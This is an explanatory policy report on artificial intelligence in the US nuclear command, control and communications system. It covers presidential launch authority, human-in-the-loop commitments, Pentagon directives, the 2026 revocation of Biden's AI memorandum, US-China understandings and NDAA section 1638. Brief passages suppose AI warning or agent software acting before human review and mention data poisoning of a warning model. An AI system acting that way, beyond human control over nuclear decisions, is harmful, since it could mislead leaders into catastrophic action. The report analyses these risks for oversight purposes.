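# Artificial intelligence in the United States nuclear deterrent: uses, policy and adoption

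## How does the US nuclear deterrent work, and where could AI enter it?

The United States nuclear deterrent consists of nuclear warheads, the missiles, submarines and aircraft that carry them, and the people and equipment that direct them. Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening retaliation so severe that no aggressor would accept it. The threat works only if adversaries believe that American forces could strike back under any circumstances, including just after a surprise attack on the United States.

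The US long-range nuclear forces, known as the triad, consist of intercontinental ballistic missiles in silos across the Midwest, submarines that carry ballistic missiles at sea, and bombers that can leave their bases early in a crisis. Until it expired on February 5, 2026, the New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on 700 deployed missiles and bombers (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The US forces are old, and the Congressional Budget Office (2025) expects essentially all of them to need refurbishment or replacement over the next two decades.

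Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, command posts, networks and procedures through which the president directs the nuclear triad. Hays (2026) explains in *On the Precipice* that many of its components began as analog technology and that the military is only now converting them to digital. That conversion is one of the main ways AI could enter the system.

### The president's authority

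Only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* traces this "sole authority" to NSC-30, a policy paper adopted by the National Security Council in 1948 that left the decision to the president. The Pentagon reaffirmed the president's sole authority in 2024. A Congressional Research Service briefing on launch authority notes that neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order. Officers must obey legal orders from a competent authority. Doubts about an order's legality would be more likely to lead to consultation and a changed order than to a refusal.

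The same briefing sets out the steps. If sensors detect an attack, the president joins an emergency conference call. The defense secretary and senior officers, including the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, describe the attack and the options. An aide who is always near the president carries a satchel that reportedly holds a book of prepared war plans. The president picks a plan, uses codes from a personal card to prove their identity to the Pentagon, and sends the order there and to US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for nuclear operations.

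A missile from Russia would take around 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine closer to shore perhaps half that. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to take in the information and decide. Faster software could leave more time for that decision, but the deadline applies only if the president wants to retaliate before the incoming warheads damage US weapons or the command system. A president can also wait, because submarines might survive the attack and bombers could already be in the air. The value of faster software therefore depends a good deal on how likely a president is to launch before the warheads arrive.

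Two principles, which engineers call the "always/never" rule, govern the whole system. Positive control is the assurance that nuclear weapons work when the president orders their use, and negative control is the assurance that nobody ever uses them without such an order. The two conflict, because every added lock or check is one more thing that can fail when a real order comes. Read strictly, neither principle covers a president who orders a launch because of a false warning, since the weapons would have worked as ordered and an order would have existed. Much of the worry about AI concerns this case.

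### The five functions of NC3

The standard list of NC3's functions comes from the Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), the latest review in which an administration set out its nuclear policy. Pentagon officials told Congress in March 2026 that they would not conduct a new formal review, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on STRATCOM. An older Pentagon handbook divides the same work slightly differently, into monitoring, planning, decision-making, force direction and force management.

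Detection, warning and attack characterisation turns sensor data into an attack assessment, a judgement of whether an attack is under way and what it is aimed at. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's exhaust within minutes of liftoff, and ground radars then track the missile in the middle of its flight. Other instruments detect nuclear explosions. To guard against false alarms, the system that merges the data uses two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics (dual phenomenology). AI could enter wherever software separates a real launch from noise, tracks an object or combines data from many sensors into one picture.

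In adaptive nuclear planning, planners use presidential guidance, intelligence about an adversary's forces and the state of America's own forces to produce war plans, some of which go in the president's satchel. "Adaptive" means that they can also revise the plans during a crisis. If there is time, the president could ask STRATCOM for an option that was not prepared in advance. Matching weapons to targets is laborious, and redoing it after a submarine becomes unavailable or a target moves is even more laborious. Optimisation software is therefore a natural fit for this work.

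At the conference, the decision-maker reviews the attack assessment and the options, then makes a decision, which may be to wait. AI would be used here as decision support, meaning software that gathers, ranks or summarises information for the decision-maker. The department's 2022 plans for the next generation of NC3 include "advanced decision support technology", though the passage does not mention AI.

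After the president chooses an option and proves their identity, the order goes to the forces as a coded emergency action message. It travels by several routes at once, including satellite links, ground-to-air radio, and very low frequency signals for submerged submarines. If the ground posts are gone, crews on the Navy's E-6B aircraft can send launch commands directly to the land-based missiles. This stage leaves little for AI to judge, since a message is either authentic and intact or it is not, but AI might help route traffic around damaged links or detect an intruder on the network.

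Commanders manage and direct forces every day, whether or not there is a crisis. They receive reports on the location and condition of weapons and crews, and send out assignments, training schedules, and orders for movements and repairs. This is probably the easiest place for AI to start, because a mistake such as wrongly predicting which pump will fail next usually wastes only a few hours of a repair crew's time.

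These functions are separate on paper. In *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, Cortino and Murphy (2026) point out that the functions would overlap in a crisis because leaders and operators would be reconciling conflicting inputs under time pressure. A tool approved for one function may therefore affect another. For example, a program that only ranks warning data also affects which options the president hears about first.

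### Size, cost and ownership

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on NC3 reports that, by some estimates, NC3 consists of about 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space. Cortino and Murphy call it a patchwork, built up over decades and never designed as a whole. Some of its warning radars also serve missile defence, its hardened communications satellites also carry conventional traffic, and defence officials have discussed joining nuclear and conventional command systems more closely. AI could therefore reach NC3 indirectly, through a shared sensor or network upgraded for another purpose.

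The Congressional Budget Office estimates that operating, sustaining and modernising these systems will cost $154 billion from 2025 through 2034. That is a little under a fifth of the $817 billion that the government's plans for nuclear forces would cost if every programme stayed on budget. About half of the NC3 money, $78 billion, goes to early warning, while communications take $41 billion and command and control $35 billion. Modernisation accounts for $79 billion of the total, which reflects Space Force plans for many more satellites to detect and track missiles. The office does not list AI spending separately, so its figures show where new software might go but not how much there will be.

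US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), headquartered at Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska, comes closest to owning the nuclear command, control and communications system (NC3). In 2018 Jim Mattis, then secretary of defense, made it the single operational commander for NC3, a role now supported by an NC3 Enterprise Center. STRATCOM develops the requirements but buys little of the equipment. Congress provided $593.8 million for its headquarters operations in fiscal 2026, while the Congressional Budget Office counts $14.1 billion for NC3 in 2025.

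The military services hold most of that money and run most of the hardware. The Air Force supplies the bombers and land-based missiles and flies the E-4B, a modified Boeing 747 that serves as the president's command post if command posts on the ground are destroyed. The Navy has the submarines and the E-6B aircraft that relay orders to them. The Space Force operates the warning satellites and radars and the hardened communications satellites.

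Several other offices share responsibility for NC3. Admiral Richard Correll, who took over STRATCOM in December 2025, listed them in written answers to the Senate Armed Services Committee before his confirmation (*Advance Policy Questions for Vice Admiral Richard A. Correll, USN*). The Pentagon's under secretary for acquisition manages NC3 as a portfolio. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), which the United States runs jointly with Canada, issues warnings of attack from the air and space, and US Space Command manages sensors worldwide. Hays thinks that too many organisations still share the responsibility, even after the reforms of 2018. AI is therefore unlikely to enter NC3 all at once. A Space Force office could buy a tool that sorts satellite data while an Air Force office buys another that schedules missile repairs, and someone would then have to check how both tools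 affect the rest of the system.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the Energy Department, designs, builds and maintains the warheads. Its administrator sits with the STRATCOM commander on the Nuclear Weapons Council, a joint body of the Energy Department and the Pentagon, but does not answer to the Pentagon for operations. The NNSA's design and production work is not among the five NC3 functions, so daily use of an AI model by scientists at a weapons laboratory is almost no evidence about AI use in nuclear command.

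### Old automation and new AI

Computers have handled air and missile warning since the 1950s. The Semi-Automatic Ground Environment (SAGE), one of the first computer networks, linked the centres that directed fighter aircraft and anti-aircraft missiles against Soviet bombers. In 1957 the United States and Canada finished a line of 57 radar stations around the Arctic Circle, also meant to detect bombers. The Soviet Union produced its first intercontinental missile that year, and the radars could not detect it. The Air Force responded with the Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, which used large radars in Alaska, Greenland and Britain. Cortino and Murphy date the system to 1961, while Hays, who gives a date for all three sites, dates it to 1967. Infrared warning satellites followed in 1970.

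Designers also automated the sending of orders. Under the Emergency Rocket Communications System, which dates from 1961, a missile would carry a transmitter aloft to broadcast launch codes to the forces if leaders could not reach them any other way.

The United States kept attack warning separate from the nuclear response. NORAD detected and characterised an attack, and a different organisation, the Strategic Air Command, would carry out the response. Hays describes this separation as a way to reduce the risk of automatic or accidental launch. The safeguard is organisational rather than technical, and it matters here because faster software for either warning or response puts pressure on the people in between.

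Whether AI is already in NC3 depends on what counts as AI. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, include much of the older automation and conclude that AI has been part of nuclear operations for decades. Yet General Anthony Cotton, Correll's predecessor, told Congress in 2025 of opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML (machine learning) into the nuclear systems architecture", which implies that adoption still lay ahead. The two statements are compatible if Cotton meant the newer kinds of AI, which is the most likely reading.

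It helps to distinguish four kinds of software. The first is hand-written automation, in which programmers write every rule. In missile early warning, the standard nuclear example, rule-based software identifies a launch and its trajectory from sensor data, and human operators then validate the result. The same input always gives the same output, so engineers can trace an error to the rule that caused it. Planners of nuclear systems have historically preferred this kind of software because they can predict and verify what it does.

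Machine learning is software that learns its rules from data. These rules can capture patterns that no programmer would think to write down, but nobody can tell how the system will handle a new case simply by reading them. Mishra and Reiner give the example of Pathfinder, a NORAD tool that merges data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors, which operators previously had to consult in separate systems. They connect Pathfinder with early warning of nuclear attack but do not establish whether its output feeds the formal attack assessment.

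A large language model is a machine-learning model, trained mainly on text, that can answer questions, draft documents and write code. In nuclear planning, it might answer an officer's questions about a long operations plan. An agent is a system that carries out a series of steps towards a goal, and is now usually built around a large language model. If a communications terminal failed, an agent might search the maintenance logs, run tests and order a replacement part. Both examples are hypothetical. As of September 2025, Mishra and Reiner described the AI going into NC3 as narrow, with each tool built for a specific function.

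The difference between AI that answers questions and AI that takes actions matters more in this field than in most. An officer who has time can check a bad summary against the original document, but once an agent has changed a setting or sent a message, a check is too late to prevent the mistake. Official policy keeps a human "in the loop" for the actions critical to a presidential decision on nuclear use, but an agent that repairs terminals may never do anything that officials regard as such an action.

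### How far a use has gone

Claims about AI in the nuclear deterrent often mix stages of adoption that are years apart, such as a general's hope for a system and a working system. This report uses five adoption levels to distinguish these stages.

| Adoption level | What has happened | Public records that can establish it | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated aim | Officials have declared that they want the use | Testimony, posture reviews | Whether anyone has started work |
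| Research | The government is paying for development | Budget requests, contract notices, laboratory papers | Classified programmes and most results |
| Trial or exercise | Military staff have tried a tool under test conditions | Testimony, official announcements, prototype contracts | The scenario and how well the tool did |
| Daily use | Staff rely on the tool in ordinary work | Users' own accounts, audits | Error rates, and which decisions the tool feeds |
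| Certified for nuclear command | The responsible authorities have approved the tool for nuclear warning, planning or orders | An audit or an explicit official statement | Nearly everything else, including test results and network links |

Some of these records are stronger evidence than others. Congressional testimony is good evidence of what commanders intend but of little else, partly because they appear before Congress to ask for money. Cotton's 2025 statement that STRATCOM would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" is therefore evidence of an aim. It still marked a change from the 2018 posture review, in which Mishra and Reiner found no direct mention of AI, only a promise of new technology for displaying and analysing information.

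Budgets and contracts show spending, which is harder to fake, but it is difficult to track AI adoption with them. The Pentagon does not generally total its spending by command, according to the Congressional Research Service, so there is no published figure for STRATCOM's overall spending or its spending on AI. Congress required a yearly assessment of the NC3 budget in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2024, which may help. A contract notice names a supplier and a purpose but seldom shows whether the product worked.

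Audits are the best public source because auditors have access that outsiders lack and no product to sell. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, has reported on the cost and schedule of several NC3 systems. Statutes show what Congress requires, such as an annual assessment of how well NC3 would withstand cyberattack, but not whether the Pentagon has complied or what it found.

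Secrecy varies across the levels. Officials announce aims freely and companies like to advertise contracts, but the details of a certified system are the least likely to be published because they would be the most useful to an adversary. The public record therefore probably overstates AI activity at the lower levels and understates it at the top. For instance, the Congressional Research Service names the main radars, satellites and aircraft in its overview of NC3, but no AI tools. This could be because no such tool has reached nuclear command, or because one has and its existence is classified.

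## What limits have presidents and the Pentagon set on AI in nuclear decisions?

The main American limit on AI in nuclear decisions is one sentence in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, though that sentence does not mention AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Biden administration promised to keep a human "in the loop" for every action "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" on starting or ending the use of nuclear weapons. Officials have since repeated the promise to Congress, added a version of it to a draft international declaration and then removed it, and rewritten it as a ban on one use of AI. In June 2026, President Trump revoked the document that contained the ban.

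These limits are all executive policy, so a president can drop them without asking Congress. Nobody outside the executive branch can easily check whether the military follows them.

The United States made a similar promise abroad in 2022, in a working paper it submitted to the United Nations with Britain and France. The three governments pledged "human control and involvement" in the same range of actions and called this a long-standing policy. Shanahan (2025) quotes the pledge in the article *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* and points out that the working paper does not mention AI either. Shanahan is a retired Air Force lieutenant general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center.

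### What the 2022 sentence covers

In military usage, a human "in the loop" must act before a system can go on to its next step, while a human "on the loop" watches and can step in. The 2022 sentence uses the stricter phrase but doesn't specify who the person must be, what they must know or whether they can refuse. A junior officer who clicks "accept" after five seconds would seem to satisfy it, as would a general who spends five minutes with the raw data.

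The most important words in the sentence are "informing" and "executing". Suppose infrared satellites detect four plumes over the Pacific, and a machine-learning program classifies them as missiles that a submarine has fired at Washington.

If the rule covered only executing the president's decision, the program could send its assessment straight to the screens of the president's emergency conference without an officer reviewing it first. It could even recommend one of the prepared war plans. After the president had decided, the rule would forbid software from sending the emergency action message or launching a missile without a person taking part. It would also forbid software from ordering a launch without the president.

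A rule that also covers informing decisions would forbid the direct line from the program to the president. An officer would have to take part before the program's verdict reached the conference, for example by checking whether radar had detected the same four missiles. That officer might then catch the mistake if the plumes were actually sunlight reflected off clouds.

The always/never rule does not cover an order based on a false warning. Only the word "informing" addresses that case, because crews who carry out such an order have still kept humans in the loop for every step of the execution.

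Neither version of the rule would ban the program itself. The military could use machine learning in warning, planning and communications as long as a person took part at the critical points. The 2022 wording leaves unclear whether the officer in the example would really be in control, with a few minutes left and a high-confidence result on the screen.

It is also unclear which actions are "critical". An attack assessment must be, and a forecast of which pump will fail next presumably is not, but most of the hard cases lie between the two. For example, an image-recognition model might count an adversary's mobile launchers weeks before a crisis. An analyst might put the count into a report, and a planner might use the report to revise an option that later goes to the president. People would be involved at every stage, but those after the analyst might not know that a model had done the counting.

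Shanahan worries about this kind of indirect influence more than about automated launch, which he considers well understood and fairly easy to prohibit. The possible routes he lists include conventional sensors, intelligence systems and large language models that staff use for general analysis. At a minimum, he wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. The 2022 sentence requires a person to be involved but doesn't require this disclosure, so that person can pass on a machine's error without knowing that a machine was involved.

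The promise also covers decisions to "terminate" nuclear use, so it arguably rules out software that could cancel or block a presidential launch order on its own, even as a safeguard. It therefore protects positive control (ensuring that authorised orders are carried out) as well as negative control (preventing unauthorised launches).

Because the sentence does not mention AI, the rule applies equally to a neural network and to a program from the 1970s, and nobody can escape it by arguing that a tool is not really AI. But it also does not address what is new about machine learning, which can raise alarms that an officer may be unable to trace to any programmed rule.

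### Two texts from 2023

Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, has only a small bearing on AI in nuclear decisions, although people often cite it as though it settled the question. The Pentagon issued the directive in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Department of Defense, the purpose is to make failures that could lead to unintended attacks less likely and less harmful.

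The directive's term "appropriate" is broad. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) cites Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service, who reads the directive as requiring human involvement in broad decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but not manual control. A person could study an area, decide to send a weapon there and then let it operate by itself. This standard is looser than requiring a human in the loop for every critical action.

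The directive mostly sets procedures. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and a slightly different group of three must approve it before the military fields it. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews for an "urgent military need". Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the revision, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change" and that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023).

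On Horowitz's account, the directive would require high-level approval for a nuclear-armed drone that chose its own targets, but would not prohibit one. The 2022 sentence probably would prohibit it. More importantly, the directive does not cover most of the AI that might enter NC3, because it applies to weapons that can select and attack targets after someone activates them. A program that classifies satellite data or ranks war plans does neither, however much it influences the president.

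The other 2023 text is the State Department's Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a set of non-binding practices that the United States invited other governments to endorse. A clause in the original draft, quoted by Shanahan, asked governments to keep "human control and involvement" in every action critical to informing or executing their own decisions on nuclear use. The United States, Britain and France had promised this almost word for word the year before. The drafters removed the clause, and the final declaration does not mention nuclear weapons or nuclear command.

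The 2022 sentence remained in US policy after the deletion, and the commander of STRATCOM was still repeating it in 2025. Most governments have no nuclear weapons, so the clause would have asked most potential signatories to promise something that did not concern them. It may also have put off nuclear-armed states that the United States hoped to bring in. The deletion shows only that the United States did not get, or stopped seeking, wide endorsement of the "informing" half of the rule. Shanahan takes it as a sign that governments agree in principle more than in practice.

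### The 2024 memorandum and the agreement with Xi

In October 2024, President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25, the first presidential directive devoted to AI in national security. The White House published a companion framework for governing AI that prohibited agencies from certain uses, including removing the human in the loop from actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions to start or end nuclear use.

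The framework kept the substance of the 2022 posture review but gave it a stronger form. The review described what the administration intended, while the framework put the nuclear case on a short list of AI uses forbidden to agencies. This was the closest the executive branch has publicly come to a formal ban. The framework still did not define "critical" or specify what the human had to do.

In November 2024 Biden met President Xi Jinping of China during a summit in Lima. According to the White House, they affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Shanahan describes the understanding somewhat more broadly, as a consensus that AI must never replace human judgement in authorising or executing a launch.

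On either description, the agreement is narrower than the American rule. It covers the decision and perhaps its execution, but not the information behind it. Either country could connect a warning program directly to its leaders' screens without breaking the agreement, although the United States' own 2022 policy would forbid this.

The statement is non-binding and has no means of verification. It is hard to imagine how an inspector could verify it, because establishing whether an officer in a command post reads a warning before passing it on is much harder than counting missiles. Shanahan nevertheless regards the agreement as an important beginning. That seems fair, because two nuclear-armed states that disagree about most other things made a public commitment that named nuclear weapons.

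### What the Trump administration has changed

In an AI strategy memo issued to the whole Pentagon on January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Basumallik and colleagues, who quote both lines, think the memo "seemingly prized speed above all else".

Those lines set a general priority and do not single out nuclear weapons. They are compatible with the 2022 sentence, since a department can buy AI quickly and still require an officer to check each warning. But they are likely to affect how officials settle doubtful cases. If it is unclear whether a planning tool is critical to informing the president, a programme manager under orders to move fast has a reason to decide that it is not. Hegseth's trade-off also looks weakest for nuclear systems, because officials can fix a contract-writing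 tool after it fails but might not have time to correct a false attack assessment.

Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on June 5, 2026. Its public text, the White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), does not contain the word "nuclear", but it "rescinds and replaces" National Security Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance".

The 2024 memorandum is therefore no longer in force. The phrase "associated guidance" most naturally includes the framework that the Biden White House published alongside it, which contained the ban on removing the human from nuclear decisions. The public text does not replace that ban.

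This does not mean that Trump has authorised AI to launch nuclear weapons. The text does not establish why the White House included the clause, or whether anyone there was thinking about nuclear weapons when drafting it. The stated complaint is that earlier administrations "imposed undue bureaucracy" that slowed the adoption of AI, and revoking a whole body of guidance for that reason would remove the nuclear ban along with everything else. Officials may also have thought the ban redundant, given the 2022 sentence.

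The new memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and operates in accordance with law and government policy. If the 2022 sentence is still government policy, this last requirement would preserve it indirectly. Trump refers several times to the chain of command, which the memorandum defines as a succession of individuals who exercise authority. That definition is hard to reconcile with a machine giving orders.

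"Controllable" is a weaker standard than "in the loop". The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes "and take corrective action as needed". A system can meet that definition even if a person corrects it only after it acts. That may be good enough for most military software, but correction could come too late for a launch order or a false warning that has already reached the president.

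The memorandum also makes no public exception for nuclear forces in its push for AI adoption. It directs agencies to give national security staff access to the most advanced models "without delay", and its definition of the national security enterprise covers the entire Pentagon, including STRATCOM. An official who wants to keep a new model out of a nuclear system will need authority from another source.

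EPIC, a privacy organisation, objected to the memorandum within days. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), it accused the administration of paying "lip service" to constitutional rights and privacy. The headline also applies to nuclear weapons, but only in the sense that a written prohibition has gone. EPIC's complaint is about civil liberties and is not evidence that the military has changed how it handles nuclear weapons.

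Trump ordered three documents that could restore a limit on AI in nuclear decisions, all due within 90 days, by September 3, 2026. One is a policy on governing AI in national security systems, which is the closest of the three to a successor to the 2024 framework. Another is a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues". Nuclear command would be an obvious subject for the annex. A limit that appears only in the annex could still bind the military, but it could not reassure an adversary or the public, which is part of the purpose of such limits.

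The last is an update of Directive 3000.09, which the secretary must then review every year. The update was still pending in late July, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published it since. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* called for tighter definitions that month. Even a much stricter directive would not cover warning and planning software unless the Pentagon extended it beyond weapons.

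The 2022 posture review is still the latest formal review, and no public document has withdrawn its sentence on human involvement. But it expresses the policy of a previous president, whose AI directive the current president has revoked. The military probably still follows the rule, since it predates the current interest in AI and fits the way officers already work, though this is an inference from habit rather than from any published order. Some senators seem to want a firmer limit. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that the Senate's draft of the next defence bill would forbid the military from using AI to decide on nuclear use.

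### STRATCOM's testimony in 2025 and 2026

Without a new posture review, the yearly testimony of STRATCOM's commander is the closest thing to a regular public statement of the rule. In March 2025, two months into Trump's second term, General Anthony Cotton gave a Senate subcommittee the strong version, in a statement that Hays quotes at length. Cotton said AI would "remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". He then repeated the 2022 formula, which begins "in all cases" and includes both "informing" and "executing".

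At the time, this showed that the officer in charge of nuclear operations still considered the Biden-era sentence to be American policy after the change of president. He also applied it explicitly to AI, which the posture review had not done.

In March 2026 STRATCOM assured Congress that AI "will not replace the human decision-making". GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports that Cotton's successor, Admiral Richard Correll, emphasised on another occasion that AI will enhance key decisions without replacing the humans who make them.

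Taken alone, the 2026 wording is weaker than Cotton's 2025 wording, which requires a person to take part in a range of actions before and after the president's decision. The 2026 wording covers the decision-making but not what feeds into it. In the example of the four plumes, a program that sent its verdict directly to the president would violate the 2025 wording but arguably comply with the 2026 wording, because the president would still decide. "Will not replace" is also a weaker requirement than "in the loop," because a machine can do almost all the work of a decision without replacing the person who approves it.

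But a change of wording in testimony is poor evidence of a change in policy. A new commander with new speechwriters will phrase things differently, and officers cannot repeal a president's or defense secretary's rule by leaving a clause out of their testimony. STRATCOM announced no change. If the administration had decided to let warning software report directly to the president, it probably would not have revealed that through a slightly softer sentence in a hearing.

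The phrase "will not replace" also does not show that the full 2022 rule is still in force, because it omits the part that matters most for AI, the requirement to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing the president. Any senator could clear this up by asking the commander whether the United States still follows that requirement.

A related disagreement concerns how the military intends to use AI. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear-armed state intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems. But in testimony six months earlier, Cotton had looked forward to machine learning in nuclear systems. Perhaps Shanahan meant AI that takes over part of the decision, while Cotton meant supporting tools. If so, their views are close, but a reassurance is of little use unless the speaker specifies which systems it covers.

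### Trump and Xi in Shenzhen

Trump met Xi in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI, short for "super intelligence", is the administration's preferred term for AI. Bessent added that SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" and called the agreement one of the trip's main achievements, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

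Bessent did not mention nuclear weapons in these remarks, but the agreement as described covers major military actions, which would include a nuclear strike. It is broader than the 2024 understanding, which dealt only with nuclear weapons.

Bessent described the agreement in several ways that differ in scope. "Any military decisions" is so broad that, read literally, it would include a ship's defensive gun that fires automatically at an incoming missile. Navies have used such guns for decades because no sailor could react in time. "Major military actions" is much narrower. In the same interview, Bessent narrowed the scope again, to the principle that neither country should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved".

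That last version concerns launching, so it falls under "executing". The first might cover more, depending on whether an attack assessment counts as a military decision. "Involved" is also vaguer than "in the loop" or "in control", since it would describe a president who approved an AI's recommendation without reading it. The phrase "decisions that SI makes" is odd too, because it implies that the machine decides and the human participates. Bessent was speaking off the cuff and probably did not intend any of these distinctions, which is a good reason not to rely on his exact words.

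Voice of America reported in November 2026 that the agreement on military decisions appeared in no written statement released after the talks. China's account was more general. It called for the two countries to keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). That wording is compatible with what Bessent described, but it could equally refer to civilian AI. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the arrangement would work.

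China and the United States can put agreements about AI in writing, but the eight results China published after Xi's state visit to the United States in September 2026 include nothing about human control of weapons. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

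The incident channel and the crisis memorandum might do more to reduce nuclear risk than a general promise. If a warning system produced a false alarm, a working line between the two militaries could help officers discover the error before anyone acted on it. So far, the public documents commit the two governments only to creating the channel and the memorandum.

If the adoption levels are applied to restraints as well as tools, the Shenzhen understanding is best treated as a stated aim, the lowest level. One cabinet member has described it, and nobody has published its terms. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could put it in writing and say whether it covers the warnings and options a leader receives before deciding.

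## What has Congress written into law?

Congress has enacted one known provision that deals specifically with AI and nuclear weapons, section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly law that sets defence policy. Section 1638 states a policy but does not prohibit anything. Members of Congress have proposed prohibitions since 2023, and one reached the Senate's draft of the fiscal 2027 NDAA, but that NDAA had not become law as of December 8, 2026.

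### From the 2023 bill to section 1638

In April 2023, Senator Ed Markey and Representatives Ted Lieu, Don Beyer and Ken Buck introduced the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. Buck was the only Republican among them. The bill would have barred the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon, or select targets for one, with an autonomous weapon that lacked meaningful human control.

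The Pentagon already had a policy of keeping a human in the loop, so the bill would have changed little at the time. It would mainly have made the policy harder to undo, because a president can revoke a memorandum alone, as Trump did in June 2026, but needs Congress to repeal a statute. The bill lapsed without becoming law when that Congress ended in January 2025.

By then Congress had enacted a milder provision, section 1638 of the fiscal 2025 NDAA, which President Biden signed in December 2024. The section states as US policy that AI should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards, including the functionality of weapons, the validation of communications from command authorities, and the principle of "positive human actions" in executing a president's decision.

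The clause on functionality concerns safeguards in the weapons themselves, such as the coded locks that prevent a crew from arming a bomb without authorisation. If engineers added a machine-learning program to the arming sequence and it released the lock after misreading a sensor, that would be a failure of negative control, which the clause plainly covers. The clause arguably also covers the opposite failure, in which the program keeps a weapon locked after a valid order.

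Validating communications means checking that an order is genuine. A crew compares the codes in an emergency action message with codes it already holds, and the two sets either match or they don't. A model that judged a message "probably authentic" from its format and route would weaken this check even if it were usually right, because an adversary could learn to fool the model.

The last clause requires a person to do something before a launch can go ahead. A system that launched unless an officer pressed a stop button would fail this requirement, because it could launch without anyone acting. This makes Section 1638 more precise than the phrase "in the loop" on this point. But it doesn't specify how many people must act or what they must know, and it applies only after the president has decided.

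None of these clauses covers actions that inform the decision, although the 2022 posture review did. In the earlier example of the four plumes, a program could send its mistaken result straight to the president's conference, and the crews could then turn their keys in full compliance with section 1638.

Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* confirms that this gap is at least partly deliberate. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section with the armed services committees, says the policy allows AI in early warning and strategic communications while people keep the final authorisation. Encode also calls this the first US policy on AI in NC3, but it is only the first statute, since the Biden White House had issued its own ban two months earlier.

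### Why a statement of policy binds less than a prohibition

Section 1638 does not prohibit officials from taking any specific action or from spending money on one. It also sets no deadline and requires no report to Congress.

Suppose an Air Force programme replaced a launch crew's key turn with an automatic relay and a stop button. Members of Congress could object that this contradicted US policy and hold a hearing. If a law prohibited the change, the Pentagon's lawyers would have to stop the programme. An officer could refuse an order to use the relay because the order would be illegal, and officials who spent money on the programme despite the ban could face penalties.

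Congress has written firmer rules on other nuclear matters. Existing law forbids the Pentagon from reducing the number of deployed land-based missiles below 400 or lowering their alert level. The Senate committee's bill for fiscal 2027 would reinforce that ban, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Summary* (2026). The same bill would cut the Air Force secretary's travel budget by 15% until the service delivers an overdue strategy for maintaining its Minuteman III missiles. Section 1638 has no comparable means of enforcement, so the law currently protects the human role in launching missiles less strongly than it protects the number of missiles.

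Still, section 1638 matters more now than when Biden signed it, because it remains in force after Trump revoked Biden's framework. An official who wanted to keep AI from executing launch orders could therefore cite it with more confidence than the 2022 posture review, but it would be much less useful to one worried about AI in warning systems.

### What the fiscal 2026 act reaches indirectly

Trump signed the next NDAA on December 18, 2025 (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Congress Ups Nuclear Arms Spending, Tightens Oversight*). The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes more than a dozen measures on AI, none of which mentions nuclear command. The guide is selective, so this is good but not conclusive evidence that the act contains no clause on AI in nuclear command.

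Several measures apply to the whole Pentagon and therefore to STRATCOM. Section 1512 may affect nuclear systems most directly. It requires a cybersecurity policy for all AI and machine-learning systems the department uses, including protection against data poisoning, in which an attacker corrupts the data a model learns from. An NC3 warning program trained on corrupted sensor data might miss a real launch or report a false one.

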